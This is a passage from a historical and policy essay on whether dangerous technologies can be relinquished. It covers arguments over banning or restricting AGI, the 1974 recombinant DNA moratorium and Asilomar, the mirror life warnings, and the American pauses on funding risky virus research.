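A better ban could avoid some of this by exempting research on friendliness and restricting chips as well as programs. It could not easily avoid giving the lead to people who ignored it, but how much harm that would do depends on how careful the previous leaders were. Yudkowsky expected the brightest researchers to lead and to be the most likely to solve the friendliness problem. He also predicted that making an AI friendly would take less than a tenth as many hours of programming as the rest of the work, so a careful project would lose little speed. If safety instead takes a lot of extra work, careful projects may lose the lead even without a ban, so a ban would do less harm.

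He thought even a failed campaign could do harm, by spreading the idea that AI is evil and making people less willing to listen to a theory of friendliness. He believed that relinquishment appealed to people mainly because they flinch from any risk they are told about, and that its advocates would therefore neither plan for failure nor notice if they had made things worse. Some advocates may well have reasoned this way, but their motives do not determine whether a ban would work.

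### Inspecting a program's goals

Yudkowsky opposed regulation as well. He pointed out that inspectors could fairly easily check compliance with one of the Foresight Institute's rules for nanotechnology, the requirement to encrypt a replicator's blueprint. They might also be able to check, with more difficulty, whether an AI project had used the design features he recommended. But he did not see how they could verify that the programmers had been honest with themselves when they explained right and wrong to the machine.

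He compared such a rule to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which consists of separate parts that are easy to change. A programmer who does not understand the idea will write code that only looks modular. AI researchers had already advertised programs as being built like the human brain when they had more in common with an earthworm's. He did not believe anyone could write a law that a court could enforce objectively and that would also guarantee a friendly AI.

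This argument does not depend on the hardware of 2001, and it is stronger against licensing AI than against banning it. An inspector who cannot tell whether a program is friendly has no sound basis for approving it, but may still be able to tell that somebody is building it. Yudkowsky did not draw this conclusion at the time. But a ban is hard to define. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who argued that there is no clear boundary between narrow AI and AGI and that attempts to draw one had failed.

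### Changing the order of inventions

Yudkowsky preferred to choose a good technology and speed up its development. A ban does nothing until its supporters have enough political power to pass it, but every extra researcher or donor can help a project a little.

*Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), recommended a broader strategy that he called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, governments would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and would delay biological weapons for as long as possible. The order can matter even if every technology is eventually developed, because a vaccine ready a year before an engineered virus could save millions of people who would die if it came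 a year later.

Bostrom chose this strategy partly because he doubted that bans could hold. He thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban might be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal with replicators that survive in the wild. He limited his claim that no ban could be watertight to a world with many independent powers and little surveillance, and to technologies that do not rely on rare materials or large manufacturing plants. The most capable AI systems of 2026 rely on large plants to make their chips and to run them, so by his criteria AI now looks somewhat easier to restrict.

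He was also more willing to use force than most advocates of relinquishment. If someone invented an assembler before there were defenses against dangerous replicators, he wanted a coalition of states to limit its uses temporarily and monitor everyone. The coalition would pressure states that refused to join and then, if necessary, attack them preemptively. This moratorium would end once reliable defenses were deployed.

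Bostrom wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, to arrive early, even though a badly programmed one came fourth on his list of eleven ways in which humanity might suddenly die out. He thought people would have to face its dangers "at some point no matter what", and that it could help them survive nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Yudkowsky made nearly the same argument.

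This argument leaves out the possibility that a superintelligence could reduce the risk from nanotechnology. Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence carries a 30 percent risk of extinction whenever it arrives, and that nanotechnology carries a 20 percent risk by itself but only 5 percent if a superintelligence is there to help.

- If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 1 − (0.70 × 0.95), or 33.5 percent.
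- If nanotechnology comes first, it is 1 − (0.80 × 0.70), or 44 percent.
- If nanotechnology comes first and the extra time for safety research reduces the risk from superintelligence to 10 percent, it is 1 − (0.80 × 0.90), or 28 percent.

Hurrying is therefore right only if waiting would not make superintelligence much safer. Yudkowsky believed it would not, because delay would make AI easier to build but not easier to make friendly. The case for hurrying has also lost much of its urgency since 2002, because nobody has built an assembler, though engineered disease could still replace nanotechnology in the argument.

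Differential development also requires people to know which technologies to slow. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that better communication networks might make AGI more dangerous by giving it more machines to reach, or less dangerous by being more resistant to attack. Goertzel and Pitt argued for investing in AGI early, while the hardware was primitive enough to keep progress gradual. Sandberg thinks differential development works best when a protective technology acts directly on a known danger, and is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are harder to predict. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, later proposed mapping possible technologies to identify the dangerous ones in advance.

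### Whether people eventually build everything they can

The doubts about bans rested on an assumption that Bostrom (2009) called the Technological Completion Conjecture in *The Future of Humanity*. It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Even a neglected technology becomes easier to develop as instruments and general knowledge improve, until a tiny effort is enough.

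Bostrom listed ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though other research continued, as would happen under a successful permanent ban on AGI. The conjecture therefore cannot be used to prove that such a ban would fail, because anyone who accepts the conjecture has already assumed that it would.

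Even if the conjecture is true, it does not establish when people will gain a capability or whether they will use it. Sandberg gives the example of the mechanical calculating machine that Charles Babbage envisioned in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991. A delay that long would be a great success for most advocates of relinquishment.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (harmful or mixed), but the urn might also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom argued that a ball cannot be put back once drawn, because a technology cannot be un-invented.

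He imagined that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If Szilard warned his colleagues without explaining why, few would stop publishing, but if he explained, he would spread the secret. If Szilard persuaded the American government to ban nuclear physics outside a few secure laboratories, universities would close their physics departments, and the dismissed physicists would try to guess the danger. Some would work it out and tell others. Even if nobody in America talked, scientists abroad would make the same discovery.

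The ban fails in this story because of what Bostrom called the semi-anarchic default condition. Governments cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global problems that require cooperation. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom hypothesized that, at some level of technology, a civilization in this condition will almost certainly be devastated. He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade.

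Bostrom considered it hopeless to relinquish technology in general, but he supported narrower restrictions. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, rather than anyone being able to buy a machine that makes it. Protection against every possible black ball would take worldwide surveillance in real time, which might have to be in place before anyone invented the technology. In 2002 he had treated limited surveillance as one reason bans are not fully effective, but by 2019 he was asking whether people should accept more of it. AI would resemble the easily made bomb he imagined only if small groups could build dangerous systems, which depends on how much computing power those systems need and what it costs.

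### Cheaper computers and expensive factories

Yudkowsky expected AI to come within reach of ever smaller groups. In 2001 chips were doubling in power every couple of years. He pictured the intelligence needed to create AI as a line that starts far above human ability and slowly falls as computers improve. If most countries banned AI, the line would eventually reach countries that had not, then smaller factions, then a lone hacker in a basement. In the end someone might create AI by accident.

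Anthony Berglas, a computer scientist who also expected AI to threaten humanity, accepted the premise about hardware and proposed restricting hardware. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, his plan called for governments to stop AGI research, outlaw more powerful hardware, make new processors less powerful and destroy existing ones.

Berglas had reason to include existing machines. Sotala and Yampolskiy report estimates of the brain's computing power ranging from 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. By November 2012 the fastest supercomputer could do about 10^16 arithmetic operations per second. The units are not strictly comparable, but a rule that covered only new computers might already have been too late. But destroying old ones would have deprived people of computing power they were using for weather forecasts, medicine and other work. Berglas later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he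 no longer thought anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, was more hopeful about control because he looked at chip factories instead of computers. He argued that progress in chips depended on a few expensive, centralized factories, which governments could easily regulate and nobody could build in secret. This complicates Yudkowsky's argument. The computer in the hacker's basement gets cheaper because a few companies spend more and more on factories, so chip production becomes more concentrated as computing power spreads.

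Later events mostly supported Branwen on this point. By the 2020s only about three companies could make the most advanced processors, and they all bought essential machinery from one Dutch company, ASML. Yudkowsky was right that computing would become much cheaper, but AI developers used the savings to train far larger systems. A lone hacker in 2026 had nowhere near enough money to train a leading model. Proposals to limit AI through its computing power rely on that fact.

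Yudkowsky's prediction may still come true for any fixed level of ability. Suppose that a dangerous system costs $1 billion to train, and that the cost of training an equally capable one halves every two years. The cost would fall to $100,000 in about 27 years. If better algorithms made it halve every year, that would take about 13 years. If governments restricted chip factories and it halved only every four years, that would take about 53. Restricting factories could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability for decades, but not prevent it forever. It would also do nothing about chips that people already own, or about a trained model that someone steals or publishes.

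Sandberg reviewed past bans and found that they can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. These findings give mixed evidence on whether an AI ban would work, because the leading systems need visible infrastructure but many people want them.

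### Chinese ships and Japanese guns

In *Enough* (2003), the environmental writer Bill McKibben argued for restraint mainly on grounds other than catastrophe. He wrote chiefly about genetic engineering, arguing that parents who engineered their children's talents would make it hard for those children to regard any achievement as their own. He also wanted AGI research to stop. He thought that people in rich countries already had enough technology to live well and could choose to leave some new technologies undeveloped. In his view, even a perfectly obedient machine could be a mistake because it might leave people with nothing worthwhile to do, a problem that better safety research would not solve.

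To show that societies can make such choices, McKibben pointed out that China had given up seafaring in the 1400s and Japan had given up firearms in the 1600s. His more recent examples were Western decisions to abandon the pesticide DDT, ozone-destroying chemicals, and genetically modified crops, though American farmers grow modified crops widely. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that Japan fought in the Second World War and China now has a navy. Reasonable substitutes existed for DDT and the ozone-destroying chemicals but probably do not exist for AGI.

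It is also doubtful that the Chinese example counts as relinquishing a technology. China's rulers restricted overseas trade on and off from 1371 to 1727, but Sandberg notes that they wanted to suppress piracy and rebellion, and that their reasons and strictness changed from one dynasty to another. They did not act because they thought ships were too dangerous a technology. Historians also disagree about how far the policy went.

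Japan is a better precedent, although it did not give up guns completely. Portuguese traders brought firearms in 1543, and Japanese armies soon used them in large numbers. After the Tokugawa shoguns ended the civil wars around 1600, they restricted gunmaking to a few licensed centers, and guns became much less important in warfare. Villagers kept some for hunting and scaring animals away from crops. Conditions were unusually favorable, with one dominant government, few gunmakers, little foreign contact and a long peace. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rapidly rearmed. Vinge's argument about competition fits the rearmament well, but it does not explain why restraint lasted two and a half centuries.

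### De Garis's war and Goertzel's nanny

Hugo de Garis, who worked on building artificial brains, expected humanity to split over whether to build godlike machines. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he called those who wanted to build them Cosmists and those who wanted to stop them Terrans. Terrans would see the machines as a threat to everyone's life and would have to attack before the machines existed, because they would lose if they waited. Cosmists would expect the attack and arm themselves. De Garis thought the resulting war could kill billions of people.

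He did not advocate restraint, though. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he thought the destruction of humanity might not matter on a cosmic scale, since the machines would be superior in every way. His forecast is useful mainly as a warning about enforcement. Violence could follow if a large minority found a ban intolerable, or if a large minority thought a decision to build the machines was suicidal. The war he predicted requires people on both sides who are willing to kill over the question. By 2026 many people cared about it, but they were arguing about laws and treaties, and no such war had begun.

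In a 2012 article, Goertzel asked whether humanity should build a global "AI nanny" to delay the singularity until people understood it better. The AI would be only somewhat more intelligent than people, and would have access to worldwide surveillance and control over many robots. It would prevent anyone from developing technologies that threatened its mission, including more powerful AI. Its designers would strongly inhibit it from changing its goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence, and would instruct it to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

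The AI nanny proposal is one of the few early proposals to address who might refuse to stop, how to check compliance and how long the restrictions should last. The nanny would watch everyone, stop violators and eventually step aside. But someone would first have to build an AGI, which is what most advocates of relinquishment want to prevent. The designers would also have little chance to correct a mistake, because the feature that keeps the nanny from abandoning good goals would also preserve bad ones. The nanny might still be easier to make safe than an unrestricted superintelligence, since its designers would not have to decide permanently what humanity should want.

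Yudkowsky had similarly thought that a friendly superintelligence, if built, would probably become a kind of operating system for the solar system, leaving people free to do as they liked but preventing anyone from creating minds in order to torture them. He rejected relinquishment by governments but expected a machine to enforce some prohibitions that they could not. Like Goertzel, he doubted humans' ability to enforce prohibitions more than he doubted prohibition itself.

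### The search for a precedent

Sotala and Yampolskiy reviewed these proposals in their survey and did not consider relinquishment viable. They found no case in which people had permanently given up a general, multi-use technology like AGI, and saw no theoretical reason to expect future attempts to succeed. Their conclusion was close to what Yudkowsky had written in 2001. Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Sotala and Yampolskiy were more favorable to regulation. They recognized that it faced many of the same difficulties, but they considered an arms race to build AGI one of the worst possible outcomes.

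The lack of a precedent for relinquishing a general-purpose technology is weaker evidence than it seems, because governments have seldom tried. Even if each serious attempt had a 45 percent chance of success, five attempts would all fail about one time in 20. Sotala and Yampolskiy do not list even five clear attempts. They also describe Branwen's argument about chip factories, which offers a theoretical reason to think that governments could at least delay AGI, but they do not explain why it would not work.

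Their test also requires people to give up a technology "for good". Japan's restrictions on firearms fail that test because they ended, but they lasted longer than the two centuries Goertzel wanted for AI.

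## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the scientists who called it

In 1974, biologists stopped some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, though they too have never permanently given up a general-purpose technology. Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA from different organisms and joining them. They usually put the result into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides, giving them large amounts of a gene or the protein it codes for.

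The pause lasted seven months. Later advocates of restraint, including some AI researchers, often cite it because the scientists who called for it also gave up work of their own.

### A student's plan and a shocked professor

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents, into the bacterium *E. coli*. She described the plan that June during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Robert Pollack, an instructor, telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so bacteria that escaped might carry tumor virus genes into people. Berg was annoyed at first, but after talking to colleagues he put off the experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the first conference on such hazards, held at Asilomar in California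 in January 1973, to Mertz's plan.

The technique became much easier that year, when Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, found a way to insert foreign DNA into plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosomes. With John Morrow, another of Berg's students, they soon got bacteria to copy frog DNA. Biologists who heard about the early results at a conference in June 1973 asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and the academy chose Berg to lead a committee.

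Other laboratories were already requesting the plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some wanted to do the same kind of tumor virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," he recalled. His private decision had stopped the experiment only in his own laboratory. In April 1974 he met a small group of colleagues at MIT, and they decided to ask the whole field to stop.

### The letter of July 1974

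The request appeared in the journal Science on 26 July. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those bacteria did not already have. This type also included plasmids with new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics.
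- **Type 2:** joining DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

They asked scientists only to weigh experiments with ordinary animal DNA carefully. They advised care because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumor viruses. Laboratories could keep putting fruit fly genes into bacteria throughout the pause, so the letter was narrower than the moratorium on recombinant DNA research that historians often describe.

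Any proposal to relinquish a technology involves four choices, and the letter settled three of them. It specified what to give up, addressed every scientist in the field, and tied the end of the pause to a condition, but it did not specify who would check compliance.

The scientists' condition for ending the moratorium was looser than people tend to remember. In one place they asked for a delay until the hazards had been better evaluated or adequate ways had been developed to stop the molecules from spreading. In another they asked scientists to wait until there had been attempts to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution of the outstanding questions". Nobody could say exactly when these conditions had been met. But they also called for an international meeting early the following year, when the question would come up again.

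The eleven scientists who signed acknowledged that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. They included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA. Cohen and Boyer were among the scientists best placed to do the experiments they were asking others to hold back from.

### The Asilomar compromise

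About 150 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, along with lawyers and journalists. Americans had called the pause, but Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, describe the European Molecular Biology Organization as key to the guidelines on both sides of the ocean.

The participants could not meet the first version of the condition. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) admitted in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that evaluating the hazards had proved extremely difficult. Opinions differed sharply, and Watson now wanted to lift the restrictions. On the last evening, several lawyers explained that a laboratory might be liable if an escaped organism made someone ill, which helped persuade those who had wanted no rules. The conference agreed that most of the work should resume, with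 precautions that matched the estimated risk. The pause ended because scientists had a plan for containing the organisms, though the danger was still almost as uncertain as before.

Containment could be physical, using equipment and rooms that kept organisms in, or biological, using bacteria and vectors that could hardly grow outside a laboratory. Vectors are the plasmids or viruses that carry foreign DNA into the bacteria. The participants sorted experiments into four levels of risk and set aside a few as too dangerous to do.

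| Experiment | Precautions in the Asilomar statement |
|---|---|
| Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Minimal risk: laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Putting frog DNA into bacteria | Low risk: restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, the safest bacteria and vectors available |
| Putting random pieces of monkey or human DNA into bacteria | Moderate risk: air pressure that keeps organisms in, plus weakened bacteria and vectors |
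| Making an established human pathogen resistant to more drugs | Moderate or high risk, depending on the pathogen |
| Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | Deferred |

Suppose that a biologist in 1975 wanted to put random pieces of human DNA into *E. coli* in order to find a particular gene. Under the Asilomar scheme the precautions followed from the risk like this:

1. One of the pieces might contain a dormant virus, which the bacteria would then copy. The participants could not put a number on this, but they thought DNA from warm-blooded animals, and especially from primates, was the likeliest to hide a virus that could infect people.
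2. The biologist would therefore need a moderate-risk laboratory. Only authorized staff could enter, and the air pressure inside would be lower than outside, so that air flowed in through any gap. Staff would wear gloves when handling infectious material, transfer it inside safety cabinets and put filters on the vacuum lines.
3. The bacteria and the vector would also have to be weakened ones with a proven inability to grow well elsewhere.
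4. The biologist would keep every piece under these conditions until its contents were fully known.
5. A purified gene with a known, harmless function could then move to a low-risk laboratory with ordinary vectors.

The last step allowed the rules to be loosened for one piece of DNA at a time, based on evidence, without another conference. The third step prolonged the delay for some experiments with human DNA, because suitable weakened bacteria did not exist yet. The participants expected to have them soon, but Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, needed more than a year to develop the first strain that regulators accepted. The delay for those experiments was therefore closer to two years than to seven months.

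### The 1976 guidelines

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They kept the four levels of physical containment, now called P1 to P4, and were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations in several places. For random pieces of primate DNA, for example, the NIH generally wanted either a P4 laboratory with weakened bacteria or a P3 laboratory with weakened bacteria that had also passed tests in animals. The NIH made compliance a condition of its grants, so it was no longer purely voluntary. Private companies remained free to ignore the rules, although most said they would comply.

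The NIH also defined "weakened" numerically, requiring that no more than one bacterium in 100 million be able to maintain the foreign DNA under conditions like those outside a laboratory. A dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria per milliliter, so if someone dropped a 10-milliliter tube down a drain, about 100 of its 10 billion bacteria might maintain the DNA. For a 10-liter vat, the number would be about 100,000, which helps explain why the Asilomar participants had deferred growing cultures of more than 10 liters when the product might be harmful.

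Even 100 survivors could multiply. The scheme made an escape less likely to matter, but it relied on the survivors competing poorly with the bacteria already living in sewers and intestines.

### The dispute in Cambridge

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a crowded city whose residents had played no part in writing the rules. Some of the university's own biologists opposed the plan, including Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held a televised public hearing the day the NIH issued its guidelines. In July 1976 the city council asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on P3 and P4 experiments for three months, and it later extended the pause.

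The city then appointed a review board of residents, including a nun, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, but nobody who worked with recombinant DNA. After questioning scientists on both sides for months, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH rules with some additional safeguards. The council passed an ordinance to that effect in February. People without scientific training had reached almost the same conclusion as the scientists at Asilomar, after a pause of about the same length.

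Cambridge's strict rules did not keep the biotechnology industry away. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, notes that Greater Boston now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world, and argues that the local rules enabled the industry instead of hindering it. That is plausible, since a company with a permit knows what it has to do and has less reason to fear opposition from its neighbors. But Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the rules contributed.

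### Relaxing the rules

The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most recombinant DNA experiments. Specialists in infectious disease had concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Government scientists also tested the risk directly by exposing mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumor virus, and found that the bacteria were a very poor way of infecting the animals. By 1982, when the United States approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria, no one had traced an outbreak of disease to recombinant DNA.

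Watson came to regret signing the letter, and others also concluded that the pause had been unnecessary. In hindsight it probably was, but nobody had run the mouse experiment in 1974, and a seven-month delay was a small sacrifice for time to think about the danger. A fairer reason to discount the precedent is that the danger was small. The episode shows that scientists can stop for a while, but not that their precautions would have contained an organism that really could spread.

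### Why scientists complied

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says it was "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. No one inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no violation came to light. But researchers in the field knew one another and published quickly, so an open violation would have been hard to hide.

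Few laboratories could do the experiments. Many needed plasmids from Cohen, who asked recipients to promise not to use them for the most worrying work. They also relied on a few public funders, such as Britain's Medical Research Council, which told the scientists it supported to observe the pause. A researcher who defied it would have risked grants and reputation to gain a lead of a few months.

The pause was also easy to observe. It covered two types of experiment, which left researchers in the field plenty of other work, and everyone knew that a meeting would reconsider it early in 1975. Nobody expected to fall behind, because rivals were waiting too.

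Compliance became less reliable when the stakes were higher. In 1977, while several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene, researchers in San Francisco used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they had destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. The breach was minor, but it came less than a year after the NIH issued its guidelines, at a laboratory that depended on NIH money.

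### Scientists as judges in their own case

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff compared them to arsonists who had formed their own fire brigade. Defenders reply that hardly anyone else knew enough in 1974 to warn of the risks, and that the letter's signers acted against their own short-term interests. This is a good defense of the letter but a weaker one of Asilomar, where people who wanted to resume their experiments decided that doing so was safe enough.

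The organizers also limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out weapons, commerce and the genetic engineering of people. But Stanford had already applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech. Yi argues that Morrow's work with Cohen and Boyer intensified the tension between safety and commercial interests.

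Leaving out weapons had a partial justification. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force only a month after Asilomar. Individual scientists had organized the meeting, and states were already addressing weapons through the treaty. But the Soviet Union was then building up its secret program, which went on to engineer antibiotic-resistant pathogens. Type 1 of the letter was meant to prevent that sort of result, but scientists observing the moratorium in university laboratories could do nothing about the Soviet work.

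The best defense of the organizers' narrow agenda is that a wider one would have produced no agreement, since four days were barely enough to settle the safety rules. But because the participants did not try to restrain weapons or profitable products, Asilomar is poor evidence about whether scientists can agree to do so.

Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, objected to the public's absence before the conference began. In an open letter, its members asked that the people most at risk, such as laboratory technicians and cleaners, be given a voice. Defenders of the conference can point out that Cambridge later gave residents a say, and that the group Britain set up in 1976 to oversee the research included trade unionists. In both cases, though, the public joined after scientists had framed the question as one of containment. Berg himself doubted that his model would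 always work. He wrote in 2008 that scientists at public institutions should raise such concerns early, because it would be too late once corporate researchers dominated a field.

### The calls not to create mirror life

The December 2024 warning against creating mirror bacteria has tested whether this kind of restraint still works. Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror-image molecules, so immune systems, antibiotics and the microbes that normally prey on bacteria might fail to stop them, and they could spread through people, animals and crops.

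*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that scientists first warned against creating mirror organisms in 1992, yet the European Union, the United States and China all later funded mirror life projects, some as recently as 2019. The 2024 warning had more effect, perhaps because some of its authors had wanted to make mirror life themselves. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have since confirmed that they will not pay for work aimed at creating mirror life, or have told the synthetic biologists they support to avoid enabling it. By July 2026 Ireland could find no group known to be trying to create it.

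The 2024 warning about mirror life resembles the 1974 call for a moratorium closely enough that the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025), a briefing for Congress, discusses them together. In both cases, leading researchers warned about a danger that nobody had demonstrated and asked their colleagues to give up only part of a field. The researchers who issued the 2024 warning wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue, since these may make longer-lasting drugs.

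But compliance has been easier so far. Berg's colleagues gave up experiments they could have started within weeks, while experts think creating mirror life would take another 10 to 30 years even if someone were working on it. Scientists have therefore given up a distant ambition. This is a real sacrifice for those who had built research programs around it, but it gives rivals no immediate advantage. The restraint would also have to last far longer. The advice could change if new evidence showed mirror bacteria to be safe, but there is no equivalent of the February 1975 meeting.

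Scientists also have to decide how early to stop. In 1974 they could wait until the dangerous experiment, because they were asking everyone to refrain from a particular step. With mirror life, much of the enabling work has other purposes, and the last step may become easy once the rest is finished. Ireland reports that the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which grew out of the 2024 warning, cautioned at the end of 2025 that other kinds of research might inadvertently make mirror life possible. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that continued progress could increase the range of people able to attempt it. Stopping earlier would be safer, but it would also prevent more useful research. In 2026 the National Academies published the proceedings of a workshop on how to govern the intermediate milestones.

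The United States government took the firmest step so far on 20 July 2026. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which expressly includes creating mirror organisms. Violators can lose their funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity that the government considers a concern. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy as a whole defines the forbidden research too broadly and would impede the response to future outbreaks.

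Mirror life still did not exist in November 2026, when RAND, an American research organization, published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026). As of September, no government had passed a law against creating it, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), and scientists disagreed about whether a ban was premature. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) want American policymakers to begin work on legislation and treaties now because both take a long time. The July policy controls only federal funding, and its drafters acknowledge that stopping privately funded work nationwide would require a new law.

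## Pausing government money for risky virus research

A government can stop an experiment it pays for without passing a law. Officials can impose such a pause in a day, and their successors can lift it as quickly. The funding agency refuses new grants for the work, withholds the next installment of existing ones, and adds conditions to the rest. Scientists can legally continue with other money, but most university laboratories have little of it. The United States used this method in 1997 to keep federal funds out of human cloning, and has used it since 2014 to restrict gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities.

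### The voluntary pause of 2012

Influenza researchers paused their own work before the government paused funding, and their funders had not ordered them to. In late 2011, groups led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. Both groups had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people.

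According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, first recommended publishing the papers without details that might help an attacker. In March 2012 it changed its mind and supported publishing revised versions in full, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

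That January, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had announced a 60-day pause on work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The pause lasted a year. Like the biologists of 1974, they halted their own research, but they had already finished the disputed experiments and continued to defend them.

They resumed in January 2013, when American health officials had nearly finished writing rules for funding such work. The rules, issued that February, set seven criteria. Epstein considers one of them the most important and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. It allowed scientists to create a dangerous virus only if the virus could also evolve naturally. Otherwise, the research could only help to fight an outbreak that it had caused.

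### The funding pause of October 2014

In 2014 federal laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild bird flu sample with H5N1. None of these accidents involved an enhanced virus, but they made it harder to believe that the best laboratories would never let one escape. A group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group urged colleagues to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until someone had measured the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was safe and essential, and that its results were too unpredictable to compare the risks and benefits accurately.

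On 17 October 2014, the White House announced a pause in new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy, which officials hoped to do in less than a year.

The government had less control over money it had already awarded. According to its Q&A (U.S. Government, 2014), it stopped work done under contract but asked scientists with grants to pause voluntarily. Computer modeling, experiments on isolated genes and most testing of natural strains could continue.

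NIH at first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* gives the final count as 21 and reports that 10 of these later received money through exemptions. The other 11 stayed on hold. Eight of them were on influenza and three on MERS, according to Science Trends' *U.S. Has Lifted A 3-Year Long Ban On Creating Deadly Viruses*.

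An agency head could grant an exemption only by determining in writing that the research was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Some of the early exemptions went, with good reason, to researchers adapting MERS to mice, who needed an animal that falls ill in order to test drugs and vaccines. But the exemption rate was nearly half, so the pause was already working as a case-by-case review, in which the agency paying for the research also decided whether it was urgent. When the pause ended, Francis Collins, the director of NIH, said the new policy was "just a way of regularizing the process".

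### How the risk assessment ended the pause

The biosecurity board spent 19 months on its review. The National Academies held two public meetings, and a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, produced an analysis of risks and benefits of about 1,000 pages.

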